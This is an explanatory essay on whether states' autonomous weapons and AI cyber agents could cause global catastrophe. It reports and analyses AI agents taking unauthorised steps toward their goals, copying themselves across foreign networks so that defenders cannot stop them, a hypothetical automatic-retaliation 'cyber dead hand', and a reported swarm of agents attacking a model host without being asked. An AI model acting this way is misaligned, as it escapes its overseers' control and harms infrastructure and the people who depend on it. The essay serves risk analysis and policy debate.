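# Could a State's Autonomous Agents Cause Global Catastrophe by Exceeding Their Mandate?

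## What it means for a state's autonomous agent to exceed its mandate

A state's autonomous agent is a machine or computer program that a government uses and that chooses some of its own actions without waiting for a person. Armed forces have long used simple ones. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes how torpedoes in the Second World War already homed in on sound after launch, and how dozens of countries now protect their warships with guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Newer agents rely on artificial intelligence (AI), and some work inside computer networks. Governments therefore face the question of how much harm such an agent could do if it went beyond what they had authorised, and whether that harm could reach the scale of a world war or a great pandemic.

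### Agents and mandates

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition depends on who selects the target, so it covers an old naval gun as well as a drone with the latest software. The directive expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, but a program that breaks into foreign networks is still a state's autonomous agent.

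An agent's mandate is the set of limits the state has authorised on its targets, area, duration, effects and methods. An agent exceeds its mandate when it acts outside those limits without an order to do so. The Department of Defense similarly requires weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or request further input from the operator.

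For example, the warship's captain may authorise its gun to fire at incoming missiles within a few kilometres of the ship for as long as an attack lasts. The gun would exceed that mandate if it shot at a friendly helicopter or kept firing after the crew had ended the engagement.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes a hypothetical cyber operation by a MAICA, an AI agent that plans and conducts cyber operations for a state without human direction of each step. A government instructs the agent to "disrupt elections in country X". The agent finds the electoral commission's website and internet addresses, looks for weak points, breaks in, reads the commission's internal documents and works out which servers hold the voter registration data. It learns from the documents that the commission prints its polling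 rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and their backups the day before printing. All of this lies within the mandate, although it is a grave attack on another country. The agent would exceed its mandate if it also cut the power to the capital, reasoning that a blackout stops people voting too.

That five-word instruction specifies a target and an effect, but not the area, duration or methods. Standing rules such as the law of war fill some of the gaps, but an agent that plans its own actions can only follow limits that someone has given it in a form it can use. If nobody has done so, even the government may find it hard to tell afterwards whether the agent exceeded its mandate.

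The gun is a narrow system, built for one task and unable to plan or act outside it. The election agent is much closer to a general-purpose agent, an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to plan and carry out many kinds of task. "General-purpose" means less than "artificial general intelligence", which Maas and colleagues use for systems that match or surpass people in many or all domains. An agent can be good at a wide range of computer work and still fall well short of that standard.

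It also matters who can run the model. A model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker cannot switch off the copies. This is relevant to self-copying, where an agent installs a working copy of itself on another machine (the research literature calls this "self-replication"). Dubber and Lazar warn that someone could rebuild a MAICA from its weights alone.

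Human supervision comes in degrees. A person may have to start each action, which soldiers call having a human in the loop, or may watch the machine and step in if something goes wrong. US doctrine is moving towards the second arrangement. In targeting principles revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The weapons directive is also under revision, so its 2023 wording may not last. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. A person who only watches can prevent harm only if it unfolds slowly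 enough for them to notice and respond. The crew of a naval gun may have a few seconds. People supervising a cyber agent may have weeks, but they could still miss the harm if it is spread across thousands of small steps that nobody reads.

### Four ways of exceeding a mandate

The simplest way for an agent to exceed its mandate is to *malfunction*. A part breaks or the code contains an error, and the machine does not do what its engineers designed it to do. The Department of Defense uses the term "failure" far more broadly. It also covers human error, lost communications, jamming, decoys, enemy tampering with the supply chain and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, several of which leave the machine in working order.

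They lead instead to a *mistaken target*. The gun's radar and software run as designed, but the gun fires at the helicopter because the helicopter's track looks like a missile's. An enemy can deliberately cause such mistakes with decoys or false signals. The directive calls the result an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. The department aims to keep these to an acceptable level at which the weapon can still do its job, rather than to zero, which a weapon could reach by never firing.

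*Spreading past the intended targets* is mainly a problem with software. A program that copies itself from machine to machine, even one with no intelligence, may reach its intended network and then spread to every other network with the same weakness. Dubber and Lazar cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs of a few hundred kilobytes each. Neither could adapt, yet they spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage.

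The remaining way for an agent to exceed its mandate is to take *an unauthorised step that serves the assigned goal*. The agent finds that a step outside its limits would help it achieve the goal, and takes it. It has identified everything correctly and nothing has broken, so there is no fault to repair. Maas and colleagues note that existing machine-learning systems often achieve their stated goals in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways. The election agent might install copies of itself on servers in other countries so that defenders could not stop it before polling day. Dubber and Lazar think self-copying could arise this way, as a strategy that the agent's planning software discovers, though engineers could also build it in deliberately. A general-purpose agent has many such steps available, whereas a gun that can only aim and fire has few.

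Real cases will mix these. An agent that copies itself to achieve its goal may also spread past its targets, and a coding error may have let it out.

### Harm that a government ordered

When a state's autonomous agent exceeds its mandate, the government that launched it will usually want to stop it, and much depends on whether it still can. A swarm of drones that massacres the people of a city on a state's orders has kept to its mandate. The crime may be enormous, but it is a different problem, because more reliable software would make the attack more effective. Preventing it depends on law, deterrence and politics.

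Harm that a state orders is sometimes hard to distinguish from harm its agent causes by exceeding its mandate. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) sort man-made dangers into "unintended consequences" and "hostile acts", but admit that they do so for convenience. Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand" that a state might set up, a program that retaliates without human input if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts the country off from the network. If it retaliates after a real attack of that kind, the harm was ordered, even though the people who gave the order may be dead. If it retaliates because a ship's anchor cut a cable, it has made a mistake and exceeded its mandate. Theft is easier to classify. If a criminal group steals a cyber agent and aims it at a hospital, the group ordered the harm, so the case is misuse, although the same precautions might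 guard against both misuse and agents exceeding their mandate.

### How much harm is a catastrophe?

Harm is local when it stays within one place or one theatre of war and is far below the scale of a world disaster. Global catastrophe means harm on the order of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses, or more. These figures come from Bostrom and Cirkovic and are the usual reference point. They count an event of that size as global even if some region escapes unharmed, but exclude one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately leave the thousandfold gap between these points vague. Their examples of past global catastrophes include the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

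An existential catastrophe is worse still. It is either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition should count only early extinction.

Other authors use different thresholds. The jurist and economist Richard Posner uses "catastrophic risk" for events of low or unknown probability that would inflict enormous losses. He gives no figure, but he places the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed some 230,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. That is about a fortieth of the ten million deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic require. Posner (2008) also uses the looser sense in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's own book, where he treats the 2005 flooding of New Orleans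 as comparable to the tsunami. Dubber and Lazar adopt Posner's definition and his tsunami example. Maas and colleagues choose an intermediate threshold of at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, within a span of minutes to several years.

Suppose a cyber agent caused a series of blackouts that killed 300,000 people. Dubber and Lazar would consider this a catastrophe of the kind they warn about. Maas and colleagues would not consider it a global one, and Bostrom and Cirkovic chose not to classify events of this size. Two experts could therefore agree on the facts and likelihood of these blackouts and still appear to disagree about whether such agents pose a "catastrophic risk". WannaCry and NotPetya together caused more than the $10 billion in damage that Bostrom and Cirkovic consider too small for a global catastrophe, but the damage would have to be about seven hundred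 times greater to reach the $10 trillion they consider enough. Evidence that a cyber agent could do tsunami-scale harm is useful, but it does not establish that global harm is possible.

### The two views

One view is that when narrow military systems fail, the harm stays local. A weapon stops when it runs out of fuel or ammunition or goes without maintenance. It cannot gain new abilities during an accident, and its crew can usually shut it down. Even Dubber and Lazar, who fear catastrophe from cyber agents, liken a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident, and Maas and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons by themselves are unlikely to cause a million deaths in the near future. Sceptics can extend the argument to software. AI agents still make mistakes in situations their makers did not foresee, and large models are hard to copy unnoticed because of their size. Nuclear-armed states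 have also signalled that they want to keep AI away from the decision to launch. On this view, an agent that exceeds its mandate is a serious danger to people nearby and a serious matter for the law of war, but the harm would fall well short of a global catastrophe.

The opposing view is that the limit on damage comes from features that newer systems lack. A general-purpose agent that finds one way blocked can look for another. Its copies need only computers to run on, and once they run in many countries, seizing one machine achieves little. Dubber and Lazar add that states want cyber weapons that can threaten electricity, water and fuel supplies, so an agent that slipped out of control would already be equipped to attack the most damaging targets. They also argue that rivalry pushes governments to field such agents before fully testing them. A nuclear-adjacent system, which is connected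 to nuclear warning, communications, planning or forces but has no authority to launch, might still mislead the people who have that authority. Maas and colleagues see a much greater potential for global catastrophe in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons than in autonomous weapons alone.

These views are largely about different machines, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Someone can accept all of the first view's claims about guns and drones and still worry about self-copying agents. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous MAICA. The disagreement is about what states will build, what they will connect it to, and whether the engineering obstacles to a durable, self-copying agent will remain.

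A single machine could not accidentally kill ten million people unless it set off a nuclear weapon or something similar. Otherwise, something has to multiply the first error, which could happen in three main ways. The first is that many weapons fail at once because they run the same software or receive the same faulty command. If each killed ten people, a million would have to fail together to reach the global threshold of ten million deaths. Turchin and Denkenberger, whose work Maas and colleagues discuss, think command errors in autonomous armies could cause damage on a global scale, but they think broad instability is more likely.

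Copies of an agent could also spread without a factory having to build anything, and the harm would then depend on how many vulnerable machines they could reach. An error that did little damage in itself could provoke a reaction from people or governments. A false warning or a stray attack might convince a government that a war had begun, and the deaths would then come from escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of the conflict. Deaths caused by soldiers following orders should still count as part of the harm from the machine's error, because nobody would have given those orders without it.

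## The argument that narrow weapons fail locally

The argument that narrow weapons fail locally starts from the fact that a weapon exceeding its mandate can keep doing harm only while it has fuel and ammunition and nobody has stopped it. A drone has to take off within range of whatever it hits. It cannot make more ammunition or build another drone, so it depends on factories and depots that people control. Dubber and Lazar compare such a failure to an industrial accident, and their comparison carries more weight because they think other researchers underrate the dangers of military AI.

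### A ceiling on the harm

These limits put a ceiling on the number of people a failure can kill directly:

*most deaths possible = units that fail × munitions per unit × deaths per munition*

A unit is one drone, gun or launcher, and a munition is one missile, bomb or shell. Suppose an army launches 500 loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area until they detect a target and then dive into it, and a software fault sends all of them to the wrong targets. If each carries one warhead and kills three people, the accident kills 500 × 1 × 3 = 1,500 people. At that rate, about 3.3 million munitions would have to go wrong to kill ten million people, and about 333,000 to reach the threshold of one million deaths that Maas and colleagues use.

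The real toll should be lower, because the ceiling assumes every munition kills people and nobody intervenes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a human operator can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long the operator takes to step in. If the army in the example launched ten munitions a minute and stopped after six minutes, it would launch 60 and kill 180 people.

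Scharre compares weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. It could mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one only if that radar lay within the narrow field of view of its seeker (the sensor that finds the target) during those minutes. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is much more likely to come across something it should not attack, and its operators may be unable to call it back. But it has only one warhead, so it can hit at most one wrong target. Scharre then imagines a reusable drone with the same seeker and several missiles that attacks without human approval. It could stay up for 8 to 24 hours, roam over thousands of miles and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

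The weakest premise is that somebody can stop the weapon in time. A person who approves each shot can refuse the next one. After American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, their operators could halt the system before it hit more. Scharre points out that today's crews who only supervise a weapon usually sit close to it, on the same ship or base, and can disable it by hand. But a remote crew depends on a radio link and on software. Jamming or a cyberattack could cut the crew off from the weapon, and a designer must decide in advance whether the weapon then stops attacking or carries on alone.

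### Identical weapons failing together

The number of units that fail is the term in the formula most likely to surprise a commander. Soldiers make different mistakes, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same one in the same way. But machines of one type run the same software, so they share its flaws. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The air force had not found the problem in testing and nearly lost the aircraft.

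Tests can also make a weapon look safer than it is. Scharre considers a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces each time it meets them. In a large campaign, where there may be millions of such encounters, the weapon could attack its own side hundreds of times, even though a general might reasonably call that failure rate safe. An enemy who found a way to trigger the fault on purpose could cause many such attacks at once.

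Military planners therefore have to consider the combined damage potential of every weapon of a type operating at the same time. Scharre calls the possible result catastrophic, meaning heavy civilian casualties, mass killing of friendly troops or escalation in a crisis. The first two can be terrible and still fall far below ten million deaths. The formula should also count only the weapons in operation, not the whole arsenal, because stored weapons cannot attack. And a shared fault does not always make weapons attack. The F-22s, for example, became a danger mainly to their own pilots. To cause a very large death toll, a fault would have to make armed and active weapons choose the wrong targets, in places full of people, faster than their operators could react.

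### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Cheap drones could greatly increase the number of units. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that some autonomous weapons would count as weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill a great many people without commanding an army. The essay describes a "slaughterbot", a tiny drone with a bullet and smartphone components, which factories might produce for $100. If half of the drones succeeded and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400. An attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $40 million, and the drones might fit into one 40-foot shipping container.

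The essay's assumptions imply an average of half a death per drone. At that rate, ten million deaths would take 20 million drones and cost $4 billion, which many governments could afford. The institute also expects states to be more willing to use such weapons than nuclear ones, because drones can target particular kinds of people and leave buildings and land intact for an invader.

The essay is mostly about deliberate attacks, and harm that a government orders does not exceed a mandate. It still bears on the ceiling, because a state that owned millions of these drones could lose control of them. Maas and colleagues see several disincentives to owning that many. Nuclear-armed states already have weapons that kill on this scale for similar money or less. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead run from $18 million to $53 million.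 A swarm might match the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not a large hydrogen bomb, so generals would probably treat it as an addition to their arsenals. The institute replies in effect that the price of a warhead leaves out the billions a country must first spend on development, which makes swarms more tempting for states without nuclear weapons than for those that have them.

Maas and colleagues also doubt that industry could supply enough drones. Very small ones are easy to make in quantity, but they have little range and can hardly carry a lethal charge. For larger ones, they cite a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. They concede that a determined state could expand production quickly, and that in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up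 to a million drones. They argue that giving each drone more explosive would not solve the problem, because explosives would then be in short supply.

A sceptic who commented on the institute's essay questioned whether the drones would kill so many people even if somebody built them. The sceptic argued that the $100 models of the time could fly only about 100 metres, that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles, and that the noise of the first explosions would warn others to take cover. The batteries would then run down within minutes. The institute replied that these objections assume slow progress in attack and quick progress in defence, and that defending every public place would be very costly. Neither side had evidence from a real attack. In an accident, though, the sceptic's points should carry more weight, since nobody would have timed and spread the launch to kill as many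 people as possible.

*Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* names four conditions under which autonomous weapons would become a global catastrophic risk. Artificial general intelligence would have to arrive late compared with progress in narrow AI and manufacturing, and drones would have to cost less than a dollar each. Defences would also have to lag behind, and the world's armed forces would have to adopt swarms as strategic weapons for killing civilians. The price condition looks too strict given the institute's figures, since 20 million drones at $100 each would cost only $2 billion to make. The condition about military policy is harder to dismiss, because armies are buying drones in enormous numbers but mainly to use against soldiers and equipment at the front.

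### The drone fleets of 2025 and 2026

The war in Ukraine has made the Janes forecast out of date. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* cites independent analysts' estimates that Ukraine built about 4 million aerial and naval drones in 2025 and will build 5 or 6 million in 2026. It puts Chinese production at around 2 million a year, mostly simple civilian models. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* reports that Ukrainian intelligence estimates Russian production at 1.2 to 1.8 million. Janes was probably counting larger and more expensive aircraft, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a shortage of factories is no longer a good reason to expect small fleets.

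Ukrainian officials give higher figures. President Volodymyr Zelensky claims that the country makes 10 million drones a year and will reach 20 million, according to TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones*. Such claims tend to mix production capacity with actual output. They are also a poor guide to stocks, since an army at war uses up many of its drones soon after receiving them.

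Drones' range has also grown. Ukraine's deputy defence minister Serhii Boiev said that drones had created a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep and that the next goal was 100 kilometres, according to РБК-Україна's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026). The sceptic's figure of 100 metres is therefore too low, at least for drones larger than a slaughterbot.

Deaths per munition have not grown in the same way. TechRadar also quotes the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who said that drones had hit more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2026 and contributed to about 167,000 soldiers being killed or badly wounded. These figures are hard to verify in wartime. If they are roughly right, there was about one casualty for every five hits, partly because many of the targets were guns, vehicles or depots. At that rate, killing ten million people would take about 48 million hits, even if every casualty died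 and no drone missed. Civilians in a crowded street would be easier to kill than soldiers in trenches, so the institute's figure of 20 million drones may be a better estimate for a city. On the estimates above, Ukraine, Russia and China together make some 8 to 10 million drones a year. They would need between two and six years to make enough, and would then have to arm all of them and lose control of them at the same time.

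Most of these drones are also unlikely to fail together. Many are FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers by watching the picture from an onboard camera, so one pilot's mistake does not spread to other drones. The drones also come from different makers. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council counts more than 160 companies that build FPV drones, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). This protection would weaken if armies let software choose targets and all the makers bought that software from the same supplier. The council mentions artificial intelligence among the features that Ukraine has added to its drones.

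The upper limit has therefore risen since 2019 from thousands of attack drones to millions, but an accident with conventional drones would still have to be implausibly large to kill ten million people. This estimate assumes that the drones carry ordinary explosives. Maas and colleagues call for more research on drones that deliver chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and note that an attack on a nuclear power station could contaminate a large area. If each munition killed 100,000 people, a hundred failures would kill ten million. The argument for local failure therefore holds only while states keep such payloads off autonomous weapons and the weapons don't strike nuclear power stations.

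### How an adversary responds

The formula counts only the people whom the failing weapons kill and omits the other side's response. Scharre notes that launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, since it cannot return, but a reusable drone can patrol during a crisis before any fighting has begun. Commanders might like to send one because it puts no pilot at risk and could defend itself if the enemy jammed its radio link. Suppose it attacked an enemy radar that would be a lawful target in wartime, but its commanders had not wanted an attack. Perhaps ten people would die. The enemy would see a missile strike and have little reason to believe it was an accident.

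If the enemy's weapons were autonomous too, they might fire back before either government knew what had happened. The Future of Life Institute argues that rivalry makes this worse, because an army wants its weapons to be predictable to their own operators but not to the enemy, and faster than the enemy's. The sceptic who commented on its essay thought autonomy could also calm a crisis, since governments may find it easier not to retaliate if the first losses are machines. That is plausible when one drone shoots down another over the sea, but less so when the missile has killed a radar crew. Scharre compares the danger with automated trading on stock exchanges, where regulators can suspend trading when prices fall too fast. Nobody has the authority to suspend a war. The retaliation could kill far more people than the original failure, especially between states with nuclear weapons.

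## The argument that self-copying cyber agents could cause global harm

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that a state's cyber agent could cause catastrophe because it can copy itself onto any suitable computer it finds, whereas a drone that exceeds its mandate eventually runs out of ammunition. They expect this danger long before any superintelligent machine exists, because a state could build such an agent largely from existing tools.

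### The argument in seven steps

Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. States want cyber weapons that can threaten electricity, fuel and water, because the prospect of mass disruption and civilian deaths is a powerful means of coercion.
2. Some states, particularly smaller ones without nuclear weapons, also want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates without human input.
3. Rivalry pushes governments to field such agents as soon as they can, before testing them fully.
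4. AI tools can already handle almost every stage of a cyberattack, so building a complete agent is mainly a matter of joining the parts.
5. Software needs no fuel, ammunition or maintenance, and an agent can copy itself onto other machines.
6. Once copies run on networks in many countries, defenders cannot stop them by seizing one machine or cutting one cable.
7. An agent that escaped its government's control could therefore keep attacking essential services around the world until defenders had found every copy.

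The argument depends heavily on the agent's ability to copy itself, since Dubber and Lazar accept that a lone model in one data centre is as fragile as a single rogue weapon. They know of no self-copying cyber agent in use. They also concede that step 4 is weak at the last stage of an attack, where the agent decides for itself what to do inside the network. Their imagined agent combines several specialised programs under an "operations module" that plans the attack and directs the rest. In 2025 a reliable module of this kind was possible in principle, but nobody had shown one working.

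The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a June 2026 report that the AI company Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to conduct offensive AI cyber operations. This suggests that at least one state uses advanced AI to attack foreign networks, which brings public evidence a little closer to the scenario of self-copying cyber agents. The report does not show that the software picks its own targets or copies itself, and the presence of engineers suggests that people are still closely involved.

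Step 3 has some support from civilian policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how governments drop safety rules for fear that a rival will overtake them. Abiri thinks this is a mistake even if the aim is to stay ahead, because leads in AI are so brief. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But rules for companies differ from an army's testing schedule. A cyber command has a strong reason to test an agent before releasing it if its own country depends on the same kinds of software as its enemy.

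### Automatic retaliation

The "cyber dead hand" of step 2 is named after Cold War ideas for launching nuclear weapons after an enemy had destroyed the leadership. It is appealing because an enemy gains less from a surprise attack if retaliation follows even when nobody is left to order it, and because software costs far less than a nuclear arsenal.

But a dead hand has to treat silence from its government as a reason to act, so it becomes more dangerous when it loses contact, which is when an agent ought to become more cautious. Suppose a state hides 1,000 copies in foreign networks for ten years, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of wrongly concluding that its country is under attack. The state should expect between three and four false alarms. It could reduce that number by requiring many copies to agree before acting, but the copies would then have to communicate, which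 would make them easier to find.

A dead hand also makes a poor deterrent in one respect, because the enemy has to know about it. Dubber and Lazar themselves point out that a secret weakness in software loses its value once someone discloses it, whereas a missile still works after the enemy has photographed its silo. A state could announce that it had such an agent without saying how it worked, but its enemies might not believe it. Ordinary software updates would also close the agent's routes into foreign networks, so it would have to keep finding new ones for years without supervision. Dubber and Lazar do not name a country that has built a cyber dead hand. For now it is something a state might want, and the other steps of their argument do not depend on it.

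### Three objections and the replies

Sceptics doubt that an agent could work for long without human help, because large models still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations and an enemy would try to confuse them. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can read a network more easily than a battlefield, because network data comes in standard, labelled formats, whereas a drone has to interpret blurred images. They also point to the success of the self-spreading malware WannaCry and NotPetya.

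This reply deals with only part of the problem, because an attacker also has to make a long series of sensible decisions. If an attack takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, the attack succeeds about 12% of the time, compared with about 82% if the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Copying makes up for some of this unreliability, since a hundred copies at the lower rate should manage about twelve successful attacks, but the other 88 attempts would give defenders plenty of warning. Dubber and Lazar also recommend decoy systems that lure an agent into an isolated network, which would work only on an agent that is still fairly easy to fool.

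However, fragility does little to prevent harm from an agent that exceeds its mandate. An agent that attacks a hospital's network after mistaking it for a military one has failed at its task, but it still disables the hospital's computers.

The second objection is that copies of a large model, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes, should be easy to detect as they move between networks. Dubber and Lazar answer with four cases, including the breach at the health insurer Anthem and the 2024 leak at the telephone company AT&T, in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network before anyone noticed. They add that an agent would not need to install a full copy on every machine it entered, and that engineers can already split one model across several computers.

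Dubber and Lazar are convincing on the movement of data, but unlike a stolen file, which can sit unnoticed on a disk, a model has to run. That takes scarce and expensive hardware, whose owners are likely to notice if it slows down or their electricity bill rises. Splitting the model across distant machines avoids the need for one large computer, but Dubber and Lazar concede that delays and limited bandwidth would make the agent slower and easier to detect. They call these engineering hurdles and expect well-funded states to overcome them within a few years. They may be right, but until then an agent has to trade speed against secrecy, and a slow agent gives people more time to respond.

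Finally, states could ban such agents, but Dubber and Lazar think a ban would fail because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and especially useful to weaker countries. Inspectors could not verify compliance, since a government that showed them its tools would make them useless. Software also leaks, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency and criminals soon had them. A ban might also make defenders complacent.

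This is a good case against relying on a total ban, but it is weaker against narrower limits. A state that fears losing control of its own agents has a selfish reason not to let them copy themselves or retaliate automatically, even if its rivals don't accept the same limits. Dubber and Lazar also rely on restraint by states when they urge governments not to give these agents to proxy groups. They worry mainly that criminals and rogue states will attack deliberately. An agreement that only the major powers kept would do little to stop those attacks, but it could still prevent many accidents with the most capable agents.

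### When copies spread and when they die out

A disease spreads when each patient infects more than one other person on average. A similar condition applies to the copies of an agent:

*copies made per day × days before removal > 1*

Suppose each copy makes one new copy every two days, and defenders take four days to remove it. Each copy then makes two more before it is removed, so the number doubles with each generation, and one copy leads to about a thousand in the tenth. If defenders remove each copy of an equally capable agent within a day, it makes at most 0.5 new copies on average. A thousand copies would then make 500, those would make 250, and the outbreak would die out after about a thousand further copies.

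Since these are averages, a few badly defended networks can determine whether the agent spreads. If nine networks in ten take one day to remove a copy but the tenth takes 40, a copy lasts 4.9 days on average. At 0.5 copies a day, each copy then makes about 2.5 others, so the agent spreads even though most networks remove it quickly. This makes Dubber and Lazar's point that defences vary greatly between and within countries somewhat more important.

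Defenders may also be slow to detect these agents at first. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how public information might reveal a rogue agent, points out that existing methods for tracking attackers assume human motives and working speeds. But defenders can automate their work too, and each copy they catch helps them recognize others.

The number of suitable machines limits the spread. If each copy of an agent tries to make two others, the agent will stop multiplying once half of these machines are occupied or repaired, because half of its attempts then fail. Unlike a large AI model, a small program like WannaCry can run on almost any computer with the right weakness. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. If 20,000 machines could run a certain model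 and an attacker could break into a tenth of them, at most 2,000 copies could run on hacked machines at once. A smaller model would fit on more machines but would probably be worse at breaking into them.

An agent with stolen money might also rent computers. Cloud companies could try to block such customers, but it is uncertain how well they could identify them. Even a small number of copies could do a lot of damage. A single running copy can control thousands of ordinary computers that could never run the model themselves, and one well-placed copy may be enough to shut down a power company. The number of copies matters more for how hard the agent is to remove.

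*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides self-copying into exfiltration, which means getting the model out of its developer's computers, and adaptation, which means keeping it working somewhere else. A government that installs a whole model on a foreign network has already completed the exfiltration. If it keeps the model at home and sends out only simple tools, the agent has to escape before it can spread, and the government can still switch off the original.

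An agent would also need more than the ability to copy itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists copying alongside hiding behaviour from overseers, planning and acting without help, and evading attempts to regain control. *Signals in the Noise* reports that a 2025 study by Black and colleagues found leading models were not yet a credible threat, but could do many of the tasks that self-copying requires and might manage the whole process within a few generations. Agents have since copied themselves in controlled tests in 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* adds that current systems may lack any lasting motive to do so. That is less reassuring for a military agent, because its government might order it to survive.

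### Could the losses reach ten trillion dollars?

The best-known estimate of losses from a very large cyberattack comes from Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modeled an attack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. The average loss across three levels of severity is $3.5 trillion over five years. Losses range from $2.2 trillion at the lowest level to $16 trillion at the highest, and the published averages imply roughly $9 trillion to $10 trillion for the middle level.

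The worst case is therefore well above the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe, and the middle one is close to it. Lloyd's considers both very unlikely. It gives the lowest level a 3.32% chance of occurring within five years, the middle level 0.50% and the highest 0.12%. But it also describes them as 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which would normally mean similar percentages for each year. If that description is right, the odds over five years are almost five times as high as stated. The British government has also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

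These figures show that a cyberattack could in principle do economic harm on a global scale, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an agent that exceeded its mandate would do so. The scenario is about payments rather than power or water, and the probabilities date from 2023, before AI agents could do much hacking. The dollar threshold is also lower than it sounds. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a loss of $16 trillion over five years is about 3% of the total. That would be a deep and long recession, but it could happen without the attack itself killing anyone. By the same method, Lloyd’s *Human pandemic scenario* puts the cost of a pandemic at $13.6 trillion, nearly four times the average for the cyberattack.

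### Amodei's warning

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much more urgent warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was reacting to an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", which is a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the possible damage would grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

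If the incident happened as Amodei describes, the weak link that Dubber and Lazar identified in 2025 has become stronger, since the agents chose their own targets. But the rest of his forecast is harder to assess. He doesn't say how many machines would be affected or how long defenders would need to remove the agents. Taking over "the entire internet" would mean controlling computers with very different software and owners, including some that are rarely online. A botnet covering even a small part of it could do great harm, so the danger could be serious even if the forecast is literally wrong. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, Amodei's own figure, is at most a tenth of $10 trillion. It would be a catastrophe for many companies, but a global one only if it kept growing as he fears.

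Most of those who replied barely addressed this argument. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Critics focused on Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to end open-source development and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to RMF24's *Szef Anthropic ostrzega świat*. The Siasat Daily's *The AI race is the danger, say the people who built it* called the warning "a forecast from a man selling the product". A company preparing to sell shares may well gain from making its technology sound powerful. That is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the botnet is possible.

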